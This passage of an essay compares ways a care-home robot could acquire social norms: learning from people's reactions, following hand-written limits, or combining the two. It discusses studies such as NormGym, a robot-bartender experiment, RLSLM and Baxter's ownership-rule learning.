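Suppose taking away a walking frame has an effect of +1 on the visitor and −5 on the owner, and their expressiveness is 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The robot sees reactions of +0.9 and −0.5. These add up to +0.4, so it learns to take walking frames away, although the true total effect is −4.

If the robot knew how expressive each person was, it could divide each reaction by that person's expressiveness to recover the true effect. But dividing by 0.1 also multiplies any error in reading the reaction by ten. If the software misread a twitch of the owner's mouth as a faint smile worth +0.1, the robot would conclude that she was as pleased as the visitor.

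A rule such as "Leave walking aids within their owner's reach" would protect her without the robot having to read her face, if somebody had thought to write it. Otherwise, the robot would have to work out how the move affected her, which is hard for current models. Every model that Kim and colleagues tested did worst on the part of *LUDIUS* about dealing with several people at once, where the best one passed 77% of episodes. Six of the models averaged 87.4% on remembering and using facts about a person, but only 66.1% on keeping track of what each person knew, believed or felt. A robot might therefore remember whose frame it was without realising that she had not seen where it went.

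### Whose reactions should count

The answer depends on what the robot is trying to find out. The best evidence of whether the group has a norm comes from members with nothing at stake. To judge whether an act does harm, the robot should pay most attention to the people affected, even if they are outsiders and show little reaction. The card players' frowns are good evidence of what they enforce at their table but almost no evidence of whether the man needs tea. The visitor's smile is poor evidence on both questions, since she doesn't live in the home and the frame was only briefly in her way.

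Some decisions also belong to one person. A resident can decide where the robot stands in her own bedroom, even if everyone watching from the corridor would prefer it somewhere else.

### When to refuse a norm

A robot should refuse to follow a norm that would deny someone food, care, safety, privacy or anything else the home owes them regardless of other residents' opinions. It should follow harmless norms even when they seem pointless, such as the order in which a family serves its guests. Many norms fall between these. For example, if the regulars always choose the television channel, newcomers lose out slightly each evening, and the robot should probably leave the matter to staff instead of taking a side.

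One objection is that a list of norms for the robot to refuse imposes the designers' values on the home. Another is that a robot could refuse too much. If it rejected every norm whose purpose it couldn't see, it would reject most Awá customs for making arrows. A short list based on the home's existing legal duties would answer much of both objections. People would have to write that list, because the robot couldn't learn from frowns, however many it saw, that the man is entitled to his tea.

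The robot can refuse quietly. It could serve the man, stay well away from the card table and tell the staff that six people had objected.

### The few direct comparisons

Researchers have rarely tested learned and written norms against each other. *NormGym* comes closest, because Li and colleagues ran the same model with and without the norm. But they gave the model the correct norm every time, and a real manager might not always do that.

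Their figures allow a rough estimate of how complete a set of written rules would have to be to outperform learning. If the manager has written down the right norm in a share q of cases and nothing in the rest, a robot that relied only on her rules would take the shortest route whenever it had no rule. That route always breaks the norm in the test episodes, so the robot would succeed in about q × 90.7% of them. This exceeds the 44.0% for learning if q is above about 49%.

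If her rules covered 80% of cases, the robot would succeed about 73% of the time with the rules alone, and about 81% if it also inferred the missing norms. The second figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the robot knows which norms are missing and that these are no harder to infer than the others. The norms in *NormGym* also never change, so the test can't show which approach adapts faster.

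*How Can I Help You?* (Foster, Gaschler and Giuliani, 2013) compared a hand-written rule with a trained classifier for detecting from customers' bodies whether they wanted service from a robot bartender, though the experiment did not involve norms. The rule, based on observations of real bars, was that a customer wanted service if their head was within 30 cm of the bar and their body was turned no more than 10 degrees away from it. The classifier was trained on 5,090 labelled moments from earlier recordings and judged each new moment by the most similar one in its training data.

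On those recordings, the classifier was right 96% of the time and the rule only 66%. Always answering that nobody wanted service would have been right 78% of the time. The researchers suspect that poor data about which way people were facing hurt the rule's accuracy. They then tried both with 41 people who came to order drinks, and could analyse 58 interactions.

| | Hand-written rule | Trained classifier |
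|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect that a customer wanted service | 5.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Changes of estimate per interaction | 12.0 | 17.6 |

The classifier was faster on average, but not significantly, and the rule was significantly steadier. Customers' ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between the two. Every customer had come to order, so the experiment couldn't show which method raised more false alarms. A later test used new recordings, including some of people who did not want service. The rule was among the best methods in that test, and this classifier did worse than always answering "no".

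A written rule can still treat people unequally if the vision system that supplies its inputs is less accurate for some of them. Across both methods, the robot's estimate changed 21.1 times per interaction for women and 13.3 times for men. Foster and colleagues suspected that the robot's vision system had been trained mainly on images of men.

### Comparing the approaches by criterion

With so few direct comparisons, most of this table rests on how each approach works and on tests of its separate parts.

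| | Learning from reactions | Hard limits and formulas | Sentences that a model interprets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any norm whose breach gets a visible reaction | What the authors foresaw and sensors can detect | What the authors foresaw, plus similar cases the model recognises |
| First-day behaviour | No knowledge of local norms | Works at once | Works if the model notices that the rule applies |
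| Speed of change | Several breaches for each new norm | As soon as an engineer changes and tests it | As soon as someone edits the sentence |
| Auditability | People have to test the behaviour or search records | People can check the condition, and separately the sensors | People can read the words but have to test the interpretation |
| Resistance to manipulation | Anyone in the room can fake a reaction | An attacker has to change the software or fool the sensors | People can lie about the facts or try to talk the model round |

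How quickly a robot can adapt to a changed norm depends partly on how the norm changes. If the home introduces a quiet hour, the manager can add a sentence to the robot's written rules that morning, while a robot that learns from reactions has to disturb several residents first. If the home later abolishes the quiet hour, the robot that learned it will stay quiet, and because nobody frowns at it for being quiet, it will not learn that the norm has ended. A written rule can also remain in place after it stops being useful if nobody remembers to delete it. Learning from reactions has the advantage when a norm changes without anyone deciding to change it, such as when residents gradually start keeping an armchair free for a friend who is ill.

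The criteria that matter most depend on the norm. Coverage and adaptability matter most when breaches are common, mild and visible, because the robot gets plenty of evidence and does little harm collecting it. If breaches are rare or serious, or affect people who show little reaction, it is more important that the robot behaves well from its first day and that nobody can persuade it to abandon the rule.

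### Fixed limits with learning inside them

A designer could combine the approaches by writing down what the robot must always or never do and letting it learn the rest. The care home could set a fixed stopping distance and require the robot to knock before entering a bedroom and to serve any resident who asks. Within those limits, the robot could learn from reactions how much room to leave around a conversation. The six card players could then teach it to approach from the far side of their table, but they couldn't teach it to stop serving the man. People who fake reactions could also change only the behavior that the rules leave open.

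The limits have to block actions outright, because a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, do put a hand-written model into the reward, which suits comfort better than safety because comfort is something a robot may reasonably trade off. Their simulated agent learns a route by reinforcement learning. It gains points for progress and loses them for extra steps and for discomfort, which a formula from earlier experiments on human behaviour estimates as

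discomfort = agent's influence × person's influence / distance²

up to a fixed maximum. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the discomfort until it reaches the maximum. A person's influence is greatest in the direction they face. With the published settings, an agent directly in front of someone causes about 1.4 times as much discomfort as one directly behind them at the same distance. The space between two people who face each other is therefore especially costly to enter, although the formula has no way of knowing whether they are talking or asleep.

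Thirty people stood in virtual reality scenes while the agent walked past them, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The combined method averaged 4.21, 1.12 points above the better of two rule-based planners. This is good evidence that a hand-written account of comfort can guide a learned policy. However, Kou and colleagues collected the ratings only after training the agent, so it did not learn from the participants' reactions.

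### Reactions that trigger a question

A robot could also treat a reaction as a reason to ask about a norm. The robot arm that Stiber and colleagues built asked at once, but a robot could instead wait and ask a nurse at the end of the shift: "Two people frowned when I passed between them. Should I go round in future?"

The robot would need less evidence to ask the nurse about a norm than to change its behaviour by itself. With the invented detector, it needed three independent alarms before it changed its route, but it could ask after the second and so avoid some breaches. The nurse could also tell it how far the norm extends, which it might otherwise need many more frowns to learn. But she may not know what the residents think, and she may prefer an answer that makes her own work easier, so the robot should also ask the residents about norms that mostly affect them.

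### Corrections that become readable rules

The nurse's answer is most useful if the robot stores it in a form that people can check later. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot that does this with spoken corrections. In a demonstration, someone asked the robot, a two-armed machine called Baxter, to clear a workspace, then stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot took this as a claim of ownership, a ban on throwing away that object and a more general rule. It then left the person's other objects alone.

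It stores general rules in a short form such as

forbid trash if ownedBy any

which means that it must not throw away anything that belongs to someone. To learn a rule from examples, the program starts with a ban that has no conditions. It adds conditions, such as an owner or a colour, until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. If someone later permits an action that a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule.

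Ownership is uncertain, so the program stores it as a probability. If the probability that a wallet belongs to someone is 75%, the program treats throwing the wallet away as 75% forbidden and compares that figure with a threshold the user sets.

A correction can also mean that the robot has the right rule but the wrong facts. Someone who stops it from throwing away a mug may be teaching it a new rule or just letting it know that the mug has an owner. The program looks for new rules only if more than 10% of people's corrections conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, it keeps them and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

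In simulations with 20 blocks and three possible owners, the program had to learn three rules while it carried out a task. When told to throw away everything except what the rules protected, it made about 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a program that assumed everything was allowed. When told to collect the blocks, it made 6.3, compared with 8.75. The corrections it received were always accurate and named the true owner whenever ownership mattered.

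With fewer examples and uncertain ownership, the learned rules often meant something different from the real ones but still predicted about three-quarters of the permissions correctly. Because the rules are readable, a person can spot such a mistake and correct it. That would be much harder with a policy stored as neural network weights.

Readable rules did not protect the robot from false claims. In the demonstration, the robot refused when a second man told it to throw away an object it believed belonged to the first user. The man then claimed that the object was his alone and repeated the command, and the robot obeyed. A care home would need the robot to check with the previous owner or a member of staff before accepting such a claim.

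Tan and colleagues used words, which provided much of the information the robot needed. "That's mine" gives a reason, whereas a frown over the same mug would at most show that something was wrong. To learn rules of this kind from frowns, the robot would first have to ask someone what the frown was about.
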